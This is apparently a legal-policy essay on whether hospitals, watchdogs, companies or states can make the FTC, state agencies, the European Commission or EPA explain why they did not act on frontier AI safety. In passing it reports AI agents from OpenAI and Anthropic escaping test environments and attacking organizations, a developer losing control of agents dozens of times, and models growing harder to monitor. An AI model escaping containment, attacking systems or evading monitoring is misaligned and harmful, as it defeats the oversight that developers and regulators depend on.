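In a hypothetical petition, an association of hospitals asks the FTC to require every company that sells access to a frontier model to publish a safety case before release. As an alternative, it proposes a narrower advertising rule that would let developers call a model safe only if they published the evidence. The hospitals attach 30 statements in which developers describe their models as safe, along with reports of AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026. They have a plausible claim to standing because they buy frontier models and can show what they spend on defending their networks against AI.

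The FTC publishes the petition, receives comments and denies it a year later. A court's response depends on the reason the FTC gives in its denial letter.

### If the FTC denies having the authority

Since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what statutes mean, whether an agency claims too much power or too little. The FTC would therefore get no deference for its view that it lacks the authority to act.

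The FTC would probably lose this argument on the advertising rule. A claim that a model is safe is a claim about a product, and the FTC has long expected advertisers to have evidence for such claims. The agency has also been applying section 5 to AI. In summer 2026, following an order from the President, it proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems and on state laws that affect their outputs (FTC, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the proposal cites enforcement cases over misleading claims about what AI products can do. Having brought those cases, the FTC would find it hard to argue in court that safety claims are outside its authority.

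The hospitals' draft rule would have to define the deceptive practice it targets. In a 1979 case about trade schools, the federal appeals court in New York struck down an FTC rule because it imposed requirements without properly defining the unfair or deceptive practices they were meant to prevent. The hospitals should first define the practice as claiming that a model is safe without adequate evidence, then present publication as the way to prevent it.

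The broader duty is much harder to defend. A developer that makes no safety claims may not have deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to treat releasing a model without a safety case as unfair. Unfairness depends on whether a practice is "likely" to cause substantial injury. The FTC has long accepted that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough, but it is hard to call an enormous disaster "likely" when its probability is small. The extra security costs that hospitals already pay would meet the test more easily, if the hospitals could trace them to models released without adequate safety work.

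The government would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court gave some weight to Congress's repeated refusal to create a similar program. The FTC could make the same point about unpassed bills on frontier AI, as Cooksey did about campaign deepfakes. That argument failed for EPA in *Massachusetts*, but today's Court is more receptive to it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of models that anyone can download.

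The hospitals could fairly answer that a rule that only requires publishing a document is modest, far from the tobacco ban that worried the Court in 2000. But if the FTC could also reject a safety case as inadequate and block the release, the rule would become a licensing system, and a court would very likely want clearer authorization from Congress. Even if the rule required only disclosure, the FTC would be more likely to win than the hospitals.

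Winning on this ground could hurt the FTC later. If a court holds that the statute doesn't allow a safety-case rule, a future commission that wants one will have to overcome that ruling or wait for Congress. The agency's lawyers might therefore prefer a reason that doesn't limit its powers. The hospitals also risk a precedent that would be worse for them than an unanswered petition.

### If the FTC has other priorities

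The FTC could most safely refuse a petition by explaining that its staff have more urgent work, without conceding anything about its authority. Its statute allows section 18 rules but doesn't require them, so the agency has even more freedom to refuse than EPA had when it put off regulating coal mines.

After the Third Circuit's decision in *Coinbase*, a sentence about "other priorities" might not be enough to justify denying a petition, but the FTC could easily give fuller reasons. It could explain that its lawyers are working on children's privacy, which affects millions of families now, and that a section 18 rule would occupy them for years. It could add that, before deciding on a rule, it wants to learn from its investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI whether developers have misled anyone. A court would almost certainly accept that explanation, much as the Ninth Circuit accepted EPA's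 plan to study pollution from livestock farms first.

The hospitals might argue that Mufarrige's remark in January proves the FTC had already made up its mind, but this probably wouldn't work. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit let an FTC chairman take part in a rulemaking on children's television advertising, although he had publicly condemned such advertising. It held that challengers must clearly show an "unalterably closed mind". Mufarrige isn't a commissioner, and he was describing the agency's plans before anyone had filed this petition. His remark would matter more if the denial letter gave no better reason, because a lack of appetite is a preference that the FTC would still have to justify.

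### If the FTC thinks the science is too uncertain

The FTC could instead answer that experts disagree about catastrophic risk and have no settled method for judging a safety case. The Supreme Court set a strict test for refusals based on this kind of uncertainty in *Massachusetts*, but there EPA had to regulate once it found a danger. The FTC has no such duty, so it could probably refuse because the evidence was merely weak, as long as it discussed the evidence the hospitals had sent.

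The FTC could also rely on the requirement that a practice be prevalent, because only a handful of companies make frontier models. The hospitals would say that a practice is prevalent if most of those companies engage in it, but the FTC could reasonably answer that it should deal with five companies individually.

The FTC would have more difficulty citing unsettled science as a reason to refuse the advertising rule. It can ask whether a company has evidence for its claims without settling the probability of a catastrophe. The less anyone knows about a model's dangers, the more likely an unqualified promise of safety is to mislead people. If the hospitals make that argument prominently and the FTC responds only that the science is unsettled, a judge could find that the agency overlooked the petition's main point, though even a short answer to the argument would be enough to avoid that result.

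### If the FTC cites the President's policy

The President's stated policy is clearly against heavy regulation. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a December 2025 executive order calls for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The FTC cited the AI Action Plan as one reason for canceling the Rytr settlement, so it might well cite the same policy in its response to the hospitals.

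Justice Stevens rejected this kind of reason in *Massachusetts* as irrelevant under the Clean Air Act. The FTC would reply that its own statute leaves the choice of rules to the agency and doesn't list the permissible reasons for declining one. Because of that difference, a court might accept a concern about burdens on AI companies. But an executive order can't change what Congress told the FTC to consider, and a denial letter that mentioned only the President's wishes would be vulnerable.

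The FTC could reduce the risk by making the economic argument itself. Whether a practice is unfair depends partly on its benefits to consumers and competition, so the FTC could estimate how long safety cases would delay useful products and conclude that the delay would do too much harm. This argument would be much stronger against the general duty than against the advertising rule, because a company's misleading claims are still misleading when its product is valuable.

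### The judgment

Suppose the FTC gives only two reasons in its letter, that it lacks authority and that the President opposes new AI rules. The judge agrees that Congress hasn't clearly authorized a general duty to publish safety cases, so that part of the refusal stands.

The judge reaches a different result on the advertising rule, setting aside that part of the denial and remanding the petition. She holds that the FTC may regulate safety claims, and finds that the President's policy doesn't explain why the agency would tolerate misleading ones. The letter also doesn't address the hospitals' 30 examples. Under *Chenery*, the FTC's lawyer can't defend the denial at the hearing by arguing that children's privacy is more urgent.

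The FTC can then easily avoid writing the advertising rule. It can deny the petition again with a fuller explanation of its workload, and a court would probably uphold that. Or it can do roughly what it did after the Gonzalez petition and publish a policy statement warning developers that unsupported safety claims may be deceptive. No company would have to publish a safety case, but one that advertised its model as safe would have a good reason to have supporting evidence ready. The hospitals would also have a ruling that the FTC can regulate such claims, which a more willing commission could use.

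## Do state frontier AI laws give citizens a way to demand reasons?

The hospitals in the FTC example had to rely on a general consumer protection statute because Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. The California and New York laws require developers to publish safety information, but they don't let citizens demand reasons when officials don't enforce them. Older state laws on petitions and public duties are more useful for that, particularly in California.

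### What the AI laws provide

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Unlike California, New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

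The table compares SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) with the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue a developer for breaking the law? | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
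| Can an agency impose fines itself? | No | The new office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement |
| Who can make rules? | The Office of Emergency Services, but only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | The new office, as needed to carry out the law. It can also consider new reporting and publication duties |
| Can private persons sue under the law? | Only certain employees, over retaliation for reporting dangers | No |
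| What can the public see? | Safety frameworks, a report on each new model and, from 2027, an annual summary of incidents that names nobody | The same, with the annual summary starting in 2028, and a list of developers that have filed disclosure statements |
| What stays confidential? | Incident reports and assessments of the risks from models a developer uses internally | The same |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could find a broken promise that outsiders would miss.

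Private persons may have one indirect way to use SB 53. Only the attorney general can collect its penalties, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws. In 2013 the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit over bank fee notices, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under the federal statute the bank allegedly broke. A customer who paid for a model because of its developer's published framework could try the same argument if the developer ignored the framework. But that suit would be against the developer and would not require any state official to give reasons.

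### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

The first accusation, made in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence.

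The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under that older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

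OpenAI could argue that it had assigned the tiers privately, or that its other assessments served the same purpose. The first argument would not fully rebut the accusation, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks and the results. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it apparently didn't follow its own framework.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not have to respond to either accusation. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have said since then whether it agrees with the Midas Project. SB 53 has no procedure for filing a complaint with the attorney general, so there is no deadline for deciding one and no dismissal to challenge. By contrast, people who file complaints with the Federal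 Election Commission get a decision. The Midas Project could ask for the attorney general's records, but California's public records law exempts his investigation files.

Another state office did give a reason for inaction, because legislators asked. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. At a legislative hearing about Hugging Face on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

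That reading is plausible. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

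### Petitioning a state agency for a rule

California's general petition law is much stricter than the federal APA about when an agency must answer. Section 11340.6 of the Government Code lets any interested person ask a state agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. The petition must describe the proposed change, give reasons for it and identify the agency's authority to make it.

Under section 11340.7, the agency then has 30 days either to schedule a public hearing on the proposal or to deny the petition in writing and explain its decision on the merits. The state publishes the decision and the reasons in its weekly register of regulatory notices. Within 60 days, any interested person can ask the agency to reconsider, which starts another 30-day period.

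The SEC took almost 17 months to answer Coinbase's petition with one paragraph. A California agency that took that long would plainly be breaking the law, which requires a response within 30 days. But 30 days is too short to study a difficult technical question, so an agency that might have been persuaded has a reason to say no first. It can also grant part of a petition or take another step it thinks the petition justifies.

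New York's State Administrative Procedure Act has no provision like California's. Section 204 lets anyone ask an agency how a statute or rule it enforces applies to particular facts. Someone could use it to ask the new AI office whether an escape like the one in July would count as a critical safety incident. The answer would explain existing law, but the office would not have to say why it had not made a better rule.

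Section 5-145 of the Illinois Administrative Procedure Act lets any interested person request a rule. If the agency has not started a rulemaking within 30 days, the law treats the request as denied. The petitioner doesn't have to wait years to find out whether the agency's silence counts as a denial, but section 5-145 doesn't require the agency to give reasons.

Suppose the Midas Project wants a rule requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment, even if nobody gets hurt. It could petition California's Office of Emergency Services and get a reply within a month. The office would probably say that the legislature has defined which incidents developers must report and that the office can't expand the definition. That would be a good reason, and a court would almost certainly accept it.

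New York's office would find it harder to claim that it lacked the authority, because the RAISE Act lets it consider more reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. But it could leave the Midas Project's letter unanswered. California therefore offers the better right to petition, though New York's office could do more in response to a petition.

A narrower California petition could still succeed. O'Melveny notes that SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents. Someone could ask for a regulation requiring the office to tell people whether it has reviewed their reports. SB 53 doesn't expressly authorize that regulation, but the petitioner could argue that the duty to run a reporting system implies the power to make rules for it. The office would have to accept or reject that argument in writing.

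### Suing a state agency that does not answer

If the California office missed the 30-day deadline, the petitioner could ask a state court for a writ of mandate, California's name for mandamus, under section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The court can also review a denial, but only deferentially. In a 1976 case about what the state's health program paid optometrists, a California appeals court used a test close to arbitrary-and-capricious review under the federal APA.

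California also makes it easier to get into court. Someone who seeks a writ normally needs a personal interest in the outcome, but since at least 1945 the state's courts have accepted that a citizen's interest in seeing the law carried out can be enough when the writ would make an official perform a public duty.

Two cases about plastic bans show that the right to sue can depend on the state. In both, a trade group claimed that a local government had banned plastic products without properly studying the environmental effects. In 1991, New York's highest court dismissed the challenge to Suffolk County's ban because the group had not shown an environmental injury different from the general public's. In 2011, the California Supreme Court let makers and distributors of plastic bags challenge Manhattan Beach's ban, saying that companies as well as individuals can rely on the public-interest exception,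 but the bag makers lost on the merits.

The biologists who feared an AI-assisted attack would therefore have a much better chance of establishing standing in California than in federal court. If they petitioned the Office of Emergency Services and got no answer, they could argue that answering petitions is a public duty and that they want it performed. They would not need to show that the missing rule put them in particular danger. A judge could still turn them away if more urgent considerations outweighed the public's interest in the case.

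In New York, a challenger would bring an Article 78 proceeding, which combines mandamus with review of arbitrary decisions, and would have to show a distinct injury. Illinois courts also require an injury, but the defendant has to raise the lack of one as a defense and prove it.

These suits would work best for the few definite duties in the AI laws. New York's office "shall maintain and publish" its list of developers, so a court could order it to do so. The office must also review the incident reports that developers send, but the law says only that it "may" review reports from the public, so a member of the public who reported an incident could not use mandamus to make the office read the report.

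### Why the attorney general can stay silent

Neither a petition nor a writ of mandate would usually make an attorney general explain a decision not to sue. California's petition law covers only regulations, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to make any. The public-interest exception helps a citizen get into court, but the citizen must still identify a duty that the attorney general has. SB 53 authorizes the attorney general to sue for penalties but does not specify when he must, and New York's law provides that its attorney general "may" bring an action. State courts generally leave such choices to the prosecutor, much as federal courts do under *Chaney*.

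Withholding an explanation makes sense during an open investigation, because a public one could reveal the state's evidence or its view of the company's defenses. The case for withholding it is weaker once the attorney general has decided to drop a matter. For example, a short statement that OpenAI had assigned its risk tiers privately would show other developers how California interprets the law.

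Bonta eventually sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. His office served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he filed suit in San Francisco, seeking penalties and an order to stop the dangerous practices. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its internal policies. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

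According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company can now contest the state's facts and legal theory before a judge, while the Midas Project has no comparable way to test the attorney general's view of the missing risk tiers. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still come up in the case, but Bonta does not have to tell the Midas Project why he did or did not use it.

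## Can anyone make the European Commission explain why it does not act under the AI Act?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, is also looking into the Hugging Face attack over which Bonta sued OpenAI. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that applies to American developers if they offer their models in the EU. Most people can't make the Commission explain a decision not to use its powers under that law. A company that has built a product on someone else's model has a right to complain and could probably get reasons, although the EU courts haven't ruled on this yet.

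### What the Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offense among these risks.

The Commission can demand information, test a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let it ask for a model's weights. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. No US federal agency has a comparable set of powers designed for AI models.

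The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These dialogues may be a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but they can go on for months without producing a decision that an outsider could challenge.

### Three ways to bring a problem to the Commission

| Route | Who can use it | Must the Commission respond? | Must it give reasons for doing nothing? |
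|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone, but not about the duties of model providers | The responsible authority must take the complaint into account. The Commission promises a reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside its remit | Article 85 doesn't require it |
| Complaint under Article 89 | Companies that offer AI systems containing a general-purpose model | It promises to examine the complaint, and to say if it is ineligible | Not expressly, but it must hear the complainant before closing proceedings that the complaint started |
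| Alert under Article 90 | The Commission's scientific panel | It "may" use its powers | Article 90 doesn't require it |

Article 85 is open to the most people but is the least useful against frontier developers. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the relevant authority, usually a national regulator. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the Commission takes that role for some systems, including many built by the developer of the underlying model. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. A parent in Lyon could therefore complain that a developer's chatbot manipulates children, but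 not that the developer failed to check whether its model could escape its test environment.

Article 89 covers complaints about those duties. The version published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives "downstream providers" the right to lodge a "duly reasoned" complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers. A hospital that only uses a chatbot would not qualify. The Act covers systems that people offer for free, so a safety group might qualify by releasing a small tool built on the model it is worried about. The Commission could object that the tool was a pretext.

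Businesses that clearly qualify have reasons not to complain. They must give their names, and PPC Land notes that the company they accuse can see the file. That company may also be the supplier their product depends on.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules. An alert needs a majority of the panel, or at least 31 votes. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can start preparing one on their own initiative. Nobody outside the panel can demand an alert, but a researcher could send good evidence to the members. If the panel needs information from a developer, it has to go through the AI Office, which can refuse the request.

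### Suing over silence under Article 265

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU courts declare that an institution broke the law by failing to act. The courts can't make the missing decision themselves, but Article 266 requires the institution to comply with their ruling.

Suppose a Dutch company sells hospitals a scheduling assistant that runs on an American frontier model. In March 2027 the company complains to the Commission that the model's developer never assessed the risk of losing control of the model, and by September it has heard nothing.

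1. The company sends a formal call to act, saying which decision it wants and making clear that it will otherwise sue. The Commission receives the letter on September 1.
2. The Commission has two months, until November 1, to "define its position".
3. If the Commission stays silent, the company has another two months to sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The court's rules add ten days to that deadline.
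4. In court, the company must show that the Commission had a duty to act and that the company itself was entitled to the decision.

Most private challengers fail at the last step. Article 265 lets them sue only if the institution failed to address a binding act to them. In 1996 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended this to acts addressed to someone else that would concern the challenger "directly and individually". The court applies that test strictly. In 2021 it dismissed a case brought by families from several countries who wanted deeper cuts in EU greenhouse gas emissions. They argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the court held that this did not set them apart from everyone else. A citizen who fears an AI catastrophe would fail for the same reason, much as they would in a US federal court.

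If the Commission writes back on October 20 that it won't act, the Article 265 case is over. The Court of Justice held in 1966 that a refusal defines the Commission's position, and Article 265 covers only a failure to define one. Coinbase's delay suit ended the same way when the SEC denied its petition. The Dutch company would then have two months to seek annulment of the refusal under Article 263. It would have to show that the refusal had legal effects on it, which is difficult if it had no right to the decision it asked for.

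Member states and EU institutions such as the European Parliament can sue over a failure to act without showing that it affects them. In 2014 Sweden sued the Commission for missing a December 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission said it needed to assess the economic impact first. The General Court ruled for Sweden in December 2015, and the Commission adopted the criteria for biocides in September 2017, almost four years late.

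Sweden won because the law gave the Commission a specific task and a deadline. In an earlier case, the Parliament sued the Council, which represents the member states' governments, for having no common transport policy. The Court of Justice (1985) found a failure to act only where the treaty specified the Council's duties precisely enough. *Norton* sets a similar limit in US law.

A government worried about frontier AI would run into that problem. The AI Act does contain some definite duties. For example, it required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by February 2, 2026, a deadline the Commission missed. But the Act says only that the Commission "may" test models, restrict them and impose fines. France could easily bring a case about an untested model, but it would struggle to name a duty that the Commission had broken.

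### Bananas and BMWs

Whether the Dutch company has a right to a reasoned answer depends on which of two lines of cases the EU courts follow.

In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Brussels banana trader complained that France's rules on banana imports broke EU law. It asked the Commission to take France to court, and sued when the Commission did nothing. The Court of Justice dismissed the case, holding that the Commission has discretion over whether to pursue a member state and that individuals have no right to make the Commission take a particular position. This resembles the US presumption against reviewing decisions not to enforce.

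*Automec v Commission* (1992), usually called *Automec II*, arose after BMW's Italian subsidiary ended its contract with Automec, a car dealer. Automec complained to the Commission that BMW's refusal to supply it broke competition law. The Commission rejected the complaint because Italian courts were already dealing with the dispute and could apply the same law.

The court now known as the General Court held that the Commission doesn't have to investigate every competition complaint and can set priorities. But it must carefully examine the facts and legal arguments in each complaint, and it must explain a rejection well enough for judges to review it. The Commission should weigh how much the suspected breach matters to the European market, how likely it is to prove the breach, and how much work that would take. Automec, the complainant, lost because the Commission had met these requirements.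 In 1997 the Court of Justice added that a competition complainant is entitled to a final decision, which it can challenge.

The Dutch company's complaint resembles Automec's in that it accuses a private company and relies on an express right to complain. The Act requires the Dutch company to give reasons for its complaint, which suggests that the Commission must at least read it. Article 88 also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the model providers' duties, so it can't send the Dutch company to a national regulator. The judges in *Automec II* thought a complainant could have a stronger claim to a ruling where only the Commission could give one.

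The Commission's best answer is that *Automec II* rested on detailed competition rules, which require it to tell complainants why it intends to reject a complaint and to invite their comments. The AI Act's procedural rules give a downstream provider a hearing only after the Commission has opened proceedings. The AI Act also has no equivalent to the provision in EU data protection law that lets people go to court if a national regulator hasn't told them within three months what is happening with their complaint.

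The Court of Justice also refused to extend *Automec II* in 2005. An Austrian mobile phone operator had complained to the Commission that its government was favoring a state-owned rival. The lower court thought the Commission had to examine the complaint diligently, but the Court of Justice held that the operator couldn't challenge the Commission's refusal to act.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the operator, like the banana trader, wanted the Commission to act against a member state. Disputes with governments involve political judgments that the courts have long left to the Commission, whereas a complaint about an AI developer looks more like ordinary market regulation. An EU court would therefore probably apply something like *Automec II* to downstream providers. A provider's case would be strongest if the developer had withheld technical information that Article 53 entitles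 the provider to. If the developer had instead failed to assess catastrophic risk, it would have breached a duty to the public, and the Commission could more plausibly say that the provider has no special claim to a decision.

Everyone else is in the same position as the banana trader. Citizens and campaign groups with no product of their own can send the AI Office evidence about a model, but the Act gives them no right to lodge a complaint, so the Office has none to reject.

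The Dutch company could rely on *Automec II* and still get only a letter saying that the AI Office is busy with more dangerous models. If the letter named those models and compared the risks, a court would very likely accept it, as the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's explanation about coal mines.

### Complaining to the Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Any EU citizen or resident can complain without showing an injury, as long as they have raised the matter with the institution first. The treaty also entitles EU citizens to an answer when they write to the Commission. Someone who asks why the AI Office hasn't tested a particular model and gets an evasive reply, or none, can take the matter to the Ombudsman.

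These inquiries produce explanations. After one in 1997, the Commission agreed that before it decided to close a complaint about a member state, it would tell the complainant why it intended to do so. It agreed to this even though *Star Fruit* had left complainants with no right to sue.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes an inquiry into the code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps providers comply with the Act. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to exempt some providers from the Act's duty to keep records of energy use. The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. The Ombudswoman then asked the Commission to justify that position and address the specific concern, and requested a meeting by March 20, 2026.

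The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to do anything, and the Commission can reject a recommendation. The office would also be unlikely to second-guess a technical judgment about whether a model is dangerous. But for someone who mainly wants an explanation, a complaint to the Ombudsman is cheaper than a case in the General Court and much more likely to be heard.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

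The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against any frontier developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

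OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

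Neither the Commission nor the press has mentioned a complaint or a qualified alert behind these inquiries. The companies' own disclosures more likely prompted them. The talks were already under way when the Commission published its channel for downstream complaints. The scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents on October 9, after the first requests had gone out. It then contributed questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which doesn't mention an alert. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have since urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules fully, but an open letter creates no duty to reply.

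The Commission might still decide not to act. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources, however, suggested the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

If the Commission opens proceedings and then accepts the lawyers' view, it must close the case with a decision. EU law requires such decisions to state reasons. The decision would concern the developer, so an outsider might have to request a copy under the EU's access to documents law, which has exceptions for investigations and business secrets. If the Commission never opens proceedings, it won't have to issue a closing decision.

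Before the Commission closes a case, only a downstream provider whose complaint led to the proceedings has a right to a hearing. A company that wants that right in the OpenAI or Anthropic case would have to complain before the Commission opens proceedings, and the Commission could still reply that it had started looking into the incidents on its own.

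## How could a statute make regulators answer for inaction, and should it?

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission "may" test and restrict models, and most outsiders cannot challenge a decision not to act. Congress has sometimes given American regulators less discretion. Its laws on toxic chemicals, endangered species and air pollution let outsiders demand a decision by a fixed date, and a frontier AI law could borrow from any of them.

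### A fresh trial over a toxic chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a 1976 law on industrial chemicals, gives petitioners unusual power. Section 21 (govinfo, *Citizens' petitions*) lets any person petition EPA to issue, amend or repeal certain rules. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 21*, these include rules that require companies to test a chemical, restrict its use or report information about it.

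EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the petition. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. If EPA does not answer in time, the petitioner can go to court on the same terms as after a denial, without arguing the *TRAC* factors. In either case, the petitioner has 60 days to sue.

A petitioner who asked for a new rule then gets what the text on govinfo calls a "de novo proceeding". The judge hears evidence and decides, without deferring to EPA, whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The petitioner must show that such a risk is more likely than not. As PolicyRisk explains, the judge must ignore costs and consider people who are especially sensitive to the chemical.

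If the petitioner succeeds, the judge must order EPA to start a rulemaking, though EPA still decides what to propose. EPA won the coal mine case by arguing that it had other priorities. Under Section 21, a judge may let EPA postpone the rulemaking if EPA is already tackling greater risks and lacks the resources to do both. EPA has to persuade the judge of this, whereas under the APA it would only have to give a rational explanation.

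### Ten years of litigation over fluoride

In November 2016, Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and several individuals petitioned EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water. About 200 million Americans drink water that utilities have fluoridated to prevent tooth decay, usually at 0.7 milligrams per liter (mg/L). The petitioners argued that fluoridation could harm children's developing brains. EPA denied the petition in February 2017, within the 90-day deadline, and they sued.

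EPA wanted the court to consider only the evidence in the original petition. In *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. United States EPA* (2018), Judge Edward Chen refused because he found that Congress had not meant to limit these cases that way. He held a trial in 2020, then paused the case to wait for more research, including a review by the government's National Toxicology Program. He held a second trial in early 2024 and ruled for the petitioners that September.

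Chen relied partly on an analysis linking each additional 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine to a loss of about one IQ point in her child. The median level among pregnant women in the United States was about 0.8 mg/L. He also tried a more cautious estimate, under which fluoride becomes hazardous only at 4 mg/L of drinking water. EPA normally wants exposure to stay at least ten times below a hazardous level, to protect the most sensitive people:

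4 mg/L ÷ 10 = 0.4 mg/L

Fluoridated water, at 0.7 mg/L, exceeds that. Chen found the risk unreasonable but wrote that he had not found with certainty that the water harms anyone. He left the response to EPA and suggested that it could be as mild as a warning label.

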